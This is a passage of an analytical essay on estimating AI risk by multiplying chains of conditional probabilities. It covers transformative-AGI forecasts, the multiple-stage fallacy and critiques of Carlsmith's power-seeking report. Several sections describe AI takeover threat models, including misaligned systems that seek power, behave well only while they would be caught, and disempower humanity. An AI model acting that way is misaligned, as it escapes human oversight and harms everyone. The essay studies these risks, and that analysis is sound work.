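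But reaching 10% doesn't require certainty about any step. Ten equal probabilities multiply to 0.4% if each is about 58%, to 3% if each is 70%, and to 10% if each is 79%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on how much success at one step should raise the probability of the others, which the critics dispute.

| Step | Original | No robots needed | Software arrives, cost a coin toss | Optimistic throughout |
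|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Learning | 40% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Cost | 16% | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| Robots | 60% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 46% | 46% | 80% |
| All five derailments avoided | 38% | 38% | 38% | 59% |
| Product | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5% | 28% |

The last column gives each of the five derailment steps a probability of 90%, and no other step is higher. The resulting probability is still 70 times the original and well inside the judges' range. A reader will probably accept an answer near 1% if they find the column's estimates absurd, but not if they find them moderate.

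### Steps that overlap

When the paper appeared, some critics couldn't tell what kind of algorithms its 60% estimate covered. If it covers algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power, 60% looks far too low, because such algorithms may already exist. If it covers only algorithms efficient enough to be practical, it overlaps with the learning and cost steps.

Sanders answered that it means algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. This definition partly overlaps with the requirements that AI learn faster than humans and run for $25 an hour. Those requirements are stricter, so they aren't redundant, but an algorithm that already meets the definition is much more likely than a typical one to meet them too. Sanders agreed that progress in algorithms, costs and manufacturing was heavily correlated, and said that the conditional probabilities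 already allowed for this.

The grid gives some reason to doubt that they allow for enough of it. Of the 15.6% in which AGI is cheap enough, 9.8 points come from the top row, where it needs 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less. So if the cost step succeeds, there is a 63% chance that AGI needs that little computing to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that doing a tenth of the world's work at that level would take about 300,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which factories cut chips, and they give the world at least a 90% chance of making a million. Yet their production step spreads probability evenly over seven ranges for the number of wafers needed, from under 100,000 to over a billion.

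Training explains some of this spread, since it might need far more chips than running the finished system. But a system that needs so little computing to run would probably need less to train too. Dropping the three highest levels would raise the probability of the production step from 46% to 79%. That change alone wouldn't justify the judges' estimates, but including those levels is the kind of error the critics suspected.

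A related complaint is that the steps can make up for one another. Very good algorithms can compensate for poor chips, and very cheap chips for wasteful algorithms. One critic compared the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the true chance is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that conditional probabilities account for this, but they do so only if every step is required. The grid lets algorithms and chips compensate for each other within the cost step, but the chain doesn't let costs lower than that step requires make up for slow learning.

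Slow learning may not prevent transformative AI by 2043. Critics argued that thousands of copies could practise at once, as AI systems already do in training, and that ten years is enough for a human to learn most physical skills. Sanders accepted most of this but thought that the real world would limit the pace. Self-driving companies had spent billions on fleets and human supervisors because simulation wasn't good enough, and he struggled to imagine thousands of copies learning to teach swimming by practising on children. He also said that the step would hardly matter if AGI already existed in 2023 and that it gets harder to pass the later AGI arrives, so the 40% is partly another forecast of that date.

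### AI that speeds up its own arrival

Critics thought that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had left out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. If AI becomes good at research long before it can do every job for $25 an hour, it could help design better chips, robots and algorithms, and the later steps would no longer be limited by how fast human engineers work. In any future that reaches transformative AGI by 2043, AI is presumably already impressive by 2035. Sanders agreed that the speed of AI's self-improvement was probably his biggest disagreement with the critics.

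The production estimate includes some acceleration, with a small chance that wafer output grows by 85% a year for 15 years. The authors doubt that AI would speed up production much more than this, because so much of the work is physical. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and six major improvements to the transistor each took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production. They also consider it circular to argue that AGI will build the factories needed to train the first AGI, although less capable AI could still help build them.

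Sanders added that labour isn't the only thing in short supply. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees, those people could do the work of 800, but they would still need chips for their experiments. There are already many clever people who don't work on AI, and companies choose not to hire them.

His example is less persuasive for an AI that can be copied, works around the clock and costs less than an engineer. Companies that won't pay for another thousand researchers at human wages might run a million copies at a fraction of the price. His point about chips and factories still holds, because factories take time to build however fast an AI thinks. This objection should therefore raise the probabilities of the software steps more than that of the production step.

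### Delays and lucky breaks

Critics complained that the last five steps treated delays as failures, even though a war or a depression would delay transformative AGI without making it impossible. Sanders said this misread the numbers. The 70% for war, for instance, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance that no war happens. Likewise, the calculation for depressions counts only half of them as causing such a delay.

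He also explained that the first five steps give the chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if nothing derailed it, and the last five give the chance that nothing derails it. Read literally, the chain looks odd, because if the first five steps had happened, transformative AGI would already exist and there would be nothing left to derail.

The reply answers the complaint but also shows that the derailment figures depend on the earlier ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will most likely come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would often push it past the deadline. Someone who expects it in 2033 should worry much less about a three-year interruption. Readers who raise the first five probabilities and leave the last five alone, as in the third set of inputs above, will therefore get a total that is too low.

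There is also an asymmetry. The chain has five steps for events that slow progress down and none for events that speed it up. A critic proposed three: an arms race between countries, a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has an independent 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI forward to before 2043, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The total becomes:

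0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 14%

With 1% for each event instead of 5%, the total is about 3%, still eight times the original. In his largest concession, Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events and agreed that they would lead to much higher numbers. He could still argue that even 1% is too high for events that have to make up a shortfall of decades, but the total is now much more sensitive to small guesses about rare events than to most of the ten steps.

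### Whether robots are required

Some critics saw no need for the robot step, because an AI without a body can pay people to do physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already told readers who felt this way to set the step to 100%. Sanders defended the step by pointing to the definition, arguing that if an AI runs the company but everyone still has to go to work, nearly all human jobs have not been automated. Removing the step gives 0.7%, as the second set of inputs shows, so transformative AI by 2043 remains very unlikely on this estimate.

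The objection is stronger against the definition than against the arithmetic. The contest's organisers had said that their real interest was the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity's existence. An AI could pose that threat while costing $1,000 an hour and having no body. Removing the cost and robot steps while keeping the other eight figures gives 4%, and removing the production step as well gives 9%. These results show that the 0.4% is so low largely because of requirements that a dangerous AI might not have to meet, though neither result is a probability of catastrophe.

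### The steps in late 2026

Three of the ten steps now look more likely than they did in June 2023, at least for work done on a computer. AI agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, so the 60% probability given to the algorithms step looks too low. They also learn fast where a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. This evidence doesn't show the same progress in physical work such as teaching swimming or cooking in a restaurant, which the definition of transformative AI also includes.

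The cost step has changed most. At the paper's rate of 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS per chip, its brain-sized estimate of 10²⁰ FLOPS would take 100,000 H100s, and no company devotes anything like that to a single user. Yet AI already does much writing and programming for far less than $25 per hour of human work replaced. The last and hardest jobs may not be as cheap to automate, but the brain-sized estimate has become a poor guide to the cost of useful AI. The third set of inputs, which sets the algorithm and learning steps to 100% and the cost step to 50%, gives about 5%. These inputs may overstate AI's prospects in manual work and understate them in office work.

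Chip supply has also grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In 2023 Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter, and they called its growth of 50% a year "blistering". At that rate it would have reached about $12 billion by the autumn of 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it was about $51 billion. Part of the difference comes from higher chip prices, so production has grown less than revenue. Production is still far below the highest levels of need, a hundred million wafers or more, and more chips will need more power stations.

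The robot step is still untested. Nobody makes humanoid robots at anything near 40 million a year, and a good demonstration is weak evidence that a machine will last 20,000 hours. Self-driving cars may provide earlier evidence. Sanders said in 2023 that it would fit his view if robotaxis were widespread in the United States by 2030 but still rare elsewhere. If they could expand quickly into new countries with unfamiliar signs and rules, he would take that as strong evidence that AGI was closer than he had thought.

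The probabilities for the derailment steps have hardly changed. No government has halted the development of advanced AI, China has not invaded Taiwan, and there has been no new pandemic or depression on the scale the authors had in mind. But only about a sixth of the period has passed. If the risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over the period, the 70% chance of avoiding one becomes about 74% for the remaining years. The authors expected the danger of both war and regulation to grow as AGI came closer, so a quiet start is weak evidence about the years that worried them most.

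## The multiple-stage fallacy objection

Splitting an event into a chain of steps can make it look very unlikely even when it is about to happen. The standard example is an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" listed six stages that Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on a reference site, gives them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance of the nomination.

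By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at about 75%. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose own estimate of doom is almost 100%, used this example to name the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each too low a probability, and multiply until the outcome looks improbable. Yudkowsky calls this "a doomed methodology" and says he has never reasoned this way.

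### What went wrong in Silver's forecast

The 2% may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. It is also compatible with the 75% in March, because a 38% chance at each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of getting through the last two together still multiply to about 2%. Arbital therefore places the likely mistake in the last two figures, where Silver in effect gave Trump no better than an even chance at each remaining stage even after he had passed the first four.

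The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to him. By March, bettors knew that Trump had passed four stages, how easily he had won, and which rivals were left. Someone in August who assumed only that Trump would pass those stages might reasonably have given him less than a 75% chance of the nomination. His nomination is also weak evidence against the 25% estimate, because events with a 25% chance happen one time in four.

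Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016) agreed with Silver that the main mistake was failing to build a real statistical model, and thought the data had long pointed to Trump. According to *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the same Princeton election site, Trump's nomination became nearly certain in early February, when the third stage had barely begun. If these accounts are right, better conditional probabilities would have helped Silver less than watching the polls.

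Wang also mentions a claim in Silver's post-mortem that the starting probability should have been 10–12%. Six equal stages would each need a probability of about 70% to produce that figure. The last two would then multiply to a little under 50%, still well below the markets' 75%. Raising every stage equally doesn't fix a chain whose later stages should have become much more likely once the earlier ones had happened.

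### The three components

Yudkowsky's first component of the fallacy is a failure to update on the earlier stages. People find it hard to use conditional probabilities fully even when they know they should, as Silver certainly did. Yudkowsky suspects that in August Silver pictured the Trump of August trying to collect delegates in the spring. But a Trump who reached the spring would be a stronger candidate, and his success would also show that Silver had misjudged Republican voters. People learn this quickly when they watch it happen, but they realize much less of it when they only imagine it happening.

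The second component is ignoring alternative routes, which lead to the outcome without passing through every listed stage. Arbital gives Silver's sixth stage as an example. Trump collected enough delegates during the fifth, so the convention fight that Silver had called the endgame never took place. The components overlap here. If "surviving the endgame" includes having no fight at all, the stage was necessary, but its probability should have been near 100% for a candidate who already had the delegates.

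The third component is a reluctance to give any stage a probability near 1. If each of six stages has a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%. A cautious forecaster who lowers every stage to 80% gets 26%. No single figure looks unreasonable, but the final estimate is only about a third of what it should be. A forecaster who wants a low answer can also add more stages, which Yudkowsky thinks motivated sceptics are tempted to do.

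People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. The markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which corresponds to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. If someone had proposed that 90% without a market price to support it, others would have objected that when people call events 90% likely, those events often happen less than 90% of the time.

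Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make the product too high. If the right probabilities for three steps are 95%, 95% and 2%, their product is 1.8%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80%, 80% and 10% gets 6.4%. This reluctance, the third component of the fallacy, makes estimates too low only if most of the steps are in fact likely. Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty would be a very serious mistake if the right figure were 10%, but reluctance to give extreme probabilities would not explain it.

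### Which component does the most damage

Discussions of the fallacy often focus on the error of leaving out alternative routes to an outcome. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued in 2023 that the larger error is underestimating how much success at one step should raise the probability of the next. In Carlsmith's chain, for example, most futures that end in an AI takeover are ones where his premises hold, so leaving out the other futures lowers the estimate only slightly.

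Carlsmith's figures support the ranking. In the main report he would add only a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside the chain. Even if such cases made up half the total risk, including them would double his 5%. Changes to the conditional probabilities could easily raise the estimate more. For example, raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 55%, power-seeking from 65% to 80% and disempowerment from 40% to 60% brings the product to 13%.

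The LessWrong contributor also explained why the updating is so hard. People usually build these chains because somebody else thinks the outcome is much more likely than they do. If the first three steps happen when the forecaster expected them not to, that is evidence for the other person's whole view of the matter, and the forecaster may not know what that view implies about step four. A trader who has lost money betting against the market on three unrelated companies should hesitate before a fourth bet, even with a new argument for it. The forecaster should likewise defer more to whoever has been right so far, which is hard to do when the earlier steps have only been imagined.

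The contributor had little data to offer. The people who reviewed Carlsmith's report tended to give high figures to several premises or low figures to several, but the contributor warned against trusting this much. It may show only that worried people are worried about everything. The contributor had also seen no good evidence for the common claim that multiplying stages produces systematically low answers in practice. (The laboratory evidence, which comes later, bears on this.)

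### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication itself is valid. All three components of the fallacy are mistakes in choosing the steps or the numbers. Any particular estimate may still contain these mistakes, but a critic can't show that it does just by pointing out that it has six or ten steps. The critic needs to name a step that wasn't necessary or a figure that should have been higher.

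Yudkowsky had called a post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze Kaufman after death and somebody would one day revive him. Kaufman (2016) answered the charges one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

He said his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the post explained. For example, his probability that his cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to update on earlier steps. He thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that could scan it would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of an alternative route, physical revival, but put it below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He had wanted cryonics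 to work, and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons. Long lists of possible failures can inflate a total, just as long lists of necessary steps can shrink one. He gave the example of a person who puts the chance of war at 50%, but also puts war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. These answers contradict each other unless the two wars could only happen together.

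Kaufman's positive case for the method came from business. Companies routinely estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by estimating the share that gets through each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the final share. Breaking a task into steps also guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to go more smoothly than they do. But a company can count how many visitors reach each step and correct its figures the next day, so its position is closer to the nuclear engineers' than to Carlsmith's. Kaufman thought two examples, Silver's and his own, were too few to judge the method by, and he asked readers for more.

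In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the post that made Carlsmith's report public, Gregory Lewis defended the method from experience with geopolitical forecasting. He wrote that good forecasters often split a question into steps, although the longest chain he could remember using had four. He thought this helped because people overrate the chance that something dramatic will happen and react too strongly to suggestive early signs. For instance, war seems close after a clash between two countries. Asking how likely each further step is tends to lower the estimate, and he thought the lower figure was usually better.

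Lewis and Yudkowsky therefore agree that splitting a question lowers the answer, but disagree about whether the answer was too high to begin with. In geopolitics, forecasters can look up how many clashes have led to wars. Nobody has a comparable record for AI takeovers, so it isn't clear whether the lower figure corrects an error or introduces one. Lewis also doubted that listing necessary steps is any more likely to mislead than listing alternative routes. Someone who names several paths to disaster, each not too improbable, can end up convinced that disaster is very likely.

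### The dispute over Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. He lists three biases that may affect a chain with many premises, and they closely match Yudkowsky's components. People may fail to imagine how they would update if the earlier premises were true, the total may depend too much on the number of premises, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. He accepts the third bias outright and calls his total a lower bound. He wrote the three-premise version of his argument mainly to counter the second.

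But he adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Direct estimates have the opposite weakness of hiding how much an outcome requires, and some outcomes do require many things. Someone who gives a direct estimate still judges the steps, but all at once and in a way nobody can check.

In a comment on Carlsmith's draft, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 means being about 95% confident that there will be no such catastrophe, which he thought was very confident. To him, the world looked like one in which the catastrophe happens by default. He asked what evidence would take Carlsmith above 6% or so if present evidence couldn't. His first guess was that the multiple-stage fallacy explained their disagreement.

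Bensinger also gave the natural reply to his own argument. It is reasonable to be confident that something won't happen if it is only one of many possibilities. For example, someone about to draw a ball from an urn with balls of seventeen colours can be about 94% confident that it won't be magenta. Bensinger's objection therefore holds only if AI catastrophe is not just one of many possibilities in this way.

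Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low or too high. (He gave the bottom of his range here as 0.1%, not the 1% in the later text of the report.) But he didn't think it was strange in itself to be confident that humanity will survive a particular threat. He would raise his estimate if his reasons for doubt proved weak, for example if testing did little to expose dangerous systems. He would also raise it if experts as well established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a higher figure. He added that an estimate can be sensible even if it would also have been low just before the event happened. For example, if Bob has been wrong 99 times out of 100, one should doubt his next prediction, even though it might be right.

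Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed Bensinger's claim that 5% and 95% are equally extreme. He argued that most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen. People take this one seriously because of an argument that requires several separate things to be true, so the event's probability depends on whether that argument is right. But he thought some of those things, such as the incentive to build powerful AI, deserved very high probabilities. He also allowed that a different argument might identify a common cause of several steps, in which case people should discuss that cause directly.

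Bensinger and Christiano disagree mainly about what would happen without further surprises. Bensinger thinks ordinary AI development leads to catastrophe unless something unexpected prevents it, while Christiano thinks catastrophe is the specific outcome that needs an argument. Counting Carlsmith's premises can't settle the question. A reader who agrees with Bensinger should be able to say which of the six figures is too low.

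Another commenter, Ben Pace, doubted the method more generally. He couldn't think of any great work built on six premises with a probability for each, and contrasted this approach with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's habit of examining one simple argument from many sides. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can be read as a chain of steps without the numbers. He predicted that people who rejected his 5% would mostly reject particular premises, not the practice of giving them probabilities.

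The reviews support this prediction to some extent. Lifland got 30% using the same six premises and Soares got 77% using three, so multiplying through a chain of premises doesn't have to produce a low answer. Soares still thought the method had lowered his total, however. Kokotajlo is the clearest case on the other side, since he accepted each of his own premise figures but rejected their product.

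### The charge about agentic AI

Years later, Yudkowsky returned to the report in the LessWrong comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post about people who seek modest safety measures from AI companies. He cited Carlsmith's estimate as an example of how wanting to sound moderate distorts judgment, and said that it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

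Another commenter replied that this was false. The 80% is the probability of *strong incentives* to build APS systems, if such systems are feasible. Somebody could try to build one without strong incentives, and many AI agents would not qualify as APS systems. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The commenter still thought the report committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could take over even if incentives to build APS systems were weak. This objection concerns alternative routes to takeover, so changing the 80% assigned to the premise of strong incentives would not answer it. The commenter put that premise at 90%, and later at perhaps 95%. Someone else offered to bet that the right figure was even higher, suggesting a billion dollars of spending a year as the test of "strong incentives". The first commenter had a much larger amount in mind, and was allowing for the possibility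 that a different kind of system would be more useful by the time APS systems were feasible.

The premise matters less than one would expect from the dispute about it. Raising its probability from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Even if Yudkowsky was right that 80% was absurdly low, nearly all of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty must come from other premises.

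The commenters also argued about hindsight. Yudkowsky's defenders thought Carlsmith's error was obvious enough to show a flaw in his way of thinking. One critic replied that people should get credit for correct predictions made in advance, but no extra credit for saying afterwards that the answer was obvious. Hindsight also affects how people judge Silver's forecast, which looks worse to those who know who won.

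### A five-stage estimate

A more recent case shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents. If they do, he gave a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves the agents dangerously misaligned, and if so, a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail too. If those methods fail, he gave a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and if none does, an 80% chance that the AI can defeat humanity.

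The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because he had estimated the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones had happened. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who passes three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas misaligned AI doesn't make everyone's death close to certain.

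Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying "I am conditioning on the earlier stages" doesn't prove that a forecaster has done so. He objected most to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step. In Harms's parody, a forecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year like 2093. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years. But people who had lived alongside superintelligence until 2093 would have decades of evidence that it wasn't going to kill them, so 99% would be much too low for that year. The fallacy exaggerates the danger in this case because the probabilities being multiplied are chances of survival.

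Harms's criticism is strongest against the 30% chance that better alignment methods fail. That figure applies only to futures in which ordinary training has already failed. Such a failure suggests that alignment is hard, so later attempts to prevent catastrophe should also be less likely to succeed. If the chance that better methods fail is 50% instead of 30%, and the chance that people fail to shut the systems down is 60% instead of 40%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.5%. Whether the higher figures are right depends on how alignment works and how governments react to near misses. The blogger could have thought carefully about both and still chosen the lower figures.

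### Checking a chain for the fallacy

The most direct check is to describe the world after each step before giving the next probability. For Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, a forecaster would write down that APS systems exist, that companies badly want them, that aligned ones have proved much harder to build, and that misaligned ones have done a trillion dollars of damage despite every attempt to prevent it. The description should also include the forecaster's own record. Someone who thought each earlier step unlikely would have been wrong several times in a row in this world, and should trust their remaining doubts less.

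The forecaster can also compare the product of the step probabilities with a direct estimate. This works best if the forecaster writes down the direct estimate before seeing the steps, because many reviewers of Carlsmith's premises gave totals that simply matched their products. If the two numbers differ widely, as Kokotajlo's did, the forecaster has to look for a step whose probability now seems too low, or for one they overlooked when making the direct estimate.

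Merging steps is a way to test whether the number of stages affects the answer. The superforecasters' medians from May 2023 for Carlsmith's last three premises were 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. A forecaster with those figures could instead directly estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route, given that APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and aligned ones are much harder to build. An estimate of 5% would be inconsistent with the three separate figures.

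Finally, the forecaster should look for steps that deserve 95% or more. Writing 80% means that the step fails in one future out of five, so it helps to try to describe those failures. Carlsmith could describe one for the incentives step, in which specialised programs do most of the work without ever forming an APS system. If a forecaster can think of no plausible way for a step to fail once the earlier ones have happened, 80% is probably a habit, and 95% or 99% would be more honest. Likewise, a forecaster who gives a step 10% or 20% only because 1% sounds too sure can test that figure by trying to describe how the step could happen.

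## Steps that share causes

A single underlying fact, or common cause, can make several steps in a chain more likely. If AI systems turn out to be very hard to align, for example, developers are more likely to deploy misaligned ones, and people who try to regain control afterwards are more likely to fail. Nuclear engineers allow for common causes of pump failure with a beta factor. In a chain about AI, the forecaster has to allow for them by raising the probability of each later step given the earlier ones, which people find hard to do.

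### A chain with a hidden cause

Suppose a chain has six steps and there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a "hard" world each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in an "easy" world each has a 10% chance. Within either kind, the steps are independent. Nobody knows which kind they live in.

If a hard world and an easy world are equally likely, and each of six steps has a 90% probability in the hard world and a 10% probability in the easy one, then each step has a 50% probability overall. Multiplying the six overall probabilities gives 1.6%. But all six steps happen 53% of the time in the hard world (0.9⁶) and one time in a million in the easy world (0.1⁶). The true joint probability is the average of these two, 27%, which is 17 times as high as 1.6%.

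The chain rule gives the same 27% if the forecaster updates properly. The first step happens nine times as often in hard worlds as in easy ones, so once it has happened there is a 90% chance that the world is hard. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. The rest of the chain works in the same way:

| Step | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step | Running product |
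|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 90% | 26.6% |

Most of the updating comes after the first step. If a forecaster raises the second figure from 50% to 65% and uses 65% for the rest of the chain, the product is only 6%, even though the change may seem to allow generously for the hidden cause.

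The separate probabilities don't show how strong the common cause is. If the probability of each step were 60% in one kind of world and 40% in the other, instead of 90% and 10%, each step taken alone would still have a probability of 50%, but the joint probability would be 2.5%. With 80% and 20% it would be 13%. A common cause also makes it more likely that none of the steps happens. In the original example, that probability is 27%, the same as the probability that all of them happen.

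### What the steps toward AI catastrophe might share

The difficulty of alignment is one premise in Carlsmith's chain, but it also affects the later steps on power-seeking and disempowerment. The premise is only that aligned systems are "much harder" to build, while the later steps depend on how much harder. People fighting misaligned systems would want help from aligned AI, which would be weaker if safe methods are very expensive or greatly reduce capability (a burden sometimes called an alignment tax).

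The speed at which AI capabilities grow could affect even more of the steps. Fast growth makes APS systems more likely to arrive by 2070 and leaves researchers less time to learn how to align them. Carlsmith adds that it leaves the world less time to learn from early failures and causes more upheaval in general. It also makes a lead of a few months a bigger advantage, which would help a misaligned system that got ahead of its competitors.

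Nate Soares, who put the risk at 77%, expects AI capabilities to jump. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he argues that someone who is 90% of the way to knowing how to design a working nanomachine can't build one that does 90% of the job. He also says that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do a lot that a million hours of work by six-year-olds wouldn't. Carlsmith asked how Soares's optimism would change if AI improved more slowly, or if it were harder for one system to overpower everyone else. These questions are useful because a single belief about jumps in capability could explain most of Soares's high figures.

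Soares also expects governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if alignment isn't very hard. Kokotajlo is similarly pessimistic. Institutional competence links the steps before and after deployment, since a government that lets dangerous systems onto the market will probably be slow to remove them. It also affects the alignment premise, which requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy, because they look less attractive if the law makes developers pay for the damage.

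Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI came from expecting warning shots, or at least went along with expecting them. If he is right, someone who starts to doubt that usable warnings will arrive should become more pessimistic about several premises at once. Soares doubted they would arrive, because a system would have to be strong enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop. Neel Nanda, another commissioned reviewer, suggested making warning shots a separate step. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the warning might come from people misusing AI, and complained that Carlsmith's framing neglected the correlation between catastrophes caused by misuse and by misalignment.

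These common causes affect one another too. Fast growth leaves less time for warnings and makes it harder for institutions to keep up.

A common cause doesn't always change the total much. Suppose fast and slow growth are equally likely, and that the probabilities of power-seeking and disempowerment are 80% and 70% if growth is fast but 50% and 10% if it is slow. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 26%. But the probability of both steps is 56% if growth is fast and 5% if it is slow, which averages to 30.5%. Using 30.5% instead of 26% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6%. The 27% in the earlier example is far above the naive figure because the hidden cause is very strong and affects all six steps.

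### Links that lower the joint probability

Some steps make later ones less likely. Carlsmith expects that serious harm from misaligned AI would lead to product recalls, new laws, changes in safety standards and perhaps international agreements. He notes that people have held back from powerful technologies before, such as human cloning. He also thinks he would have predicted in 1950 that there would be more nuclear weapons by 2021 than there were.

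As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of an early AI disaster. If it happens, governments react strongly and the chance of a later takeover is 10%. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%. The overall chance of takeover is therefore 20%. A forecaster who ignores the link between the two events will put the chance of a disaster followed by a takeover at 50% × 20% = 10%, but the correct figure is 50% × 10% = 5%.

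But the disaster would also be evidence that alignment is hard, like one of Carlsmith's warning shots. Whether the response or the evidence matters more depends partly on how fast capabilities grow, because laws and agreements take time.

Early harm could also directly make later harm more likely. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that behave well for a long time after deployment because people would catch them if they didn't. If other misaligned systems threw society into disorder, the risk of getting caught would fall, and the well-behaved systems might start seeking power too.

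### Giving each step a range

A forecaster who is unsure of the probability of each step can give it a range of values. Whether this changes the final answer depends on whether the values for different steps tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and the forecaster thinks these equally likely. The mean for each step is 50%. If the two ranges are independent, the product is equally likely to be 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%, and the mean of these is 25%, exactly 50% × 50%. If both steps are always low together or high together, the product is 4% or 64%, with a mean of 34%. If one is high whenever the other is low, it is always 16%. In general:

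mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is zero when the ranges are independent, positive when they tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. So a forecaster who replaces single numbers with independent ranges around the same means will get a wider spread of totals but the same mean total.

Carlsmith's random draws for his premises left out some correlations, so their mean may be too low. His low and high totals, about 1% and 40%, correspond to probabilities of 46% and 86% at each of the six steps. The mean total is 8% if a separate coin toss chooses between those two values for each step, and 21% if a single toss chooses for all six.

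The published reviews show a similar effect. Carlsmith and nine of the commissioned reviewers gave definite figures for all six premises. Averaging the ten figures for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each person's six figures and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6%. The second answer is higher because people who gave one premise a high figure tended to give the others high figures too. This correlation is between people's opinions, though, and the premises themselves may be more or less correlated.

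### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) used independent sampling to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people in the field think. Its headline figure was 1.6%. The essay was entered in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, which offered prizes for essays that changed its views about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents AGI.

The author, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that AGI exists and set no deadline for the catastrophe. The survey also added a step, because the essay was about AI that escapes human control, not AI that obeys an order to do harm.

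| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
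| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
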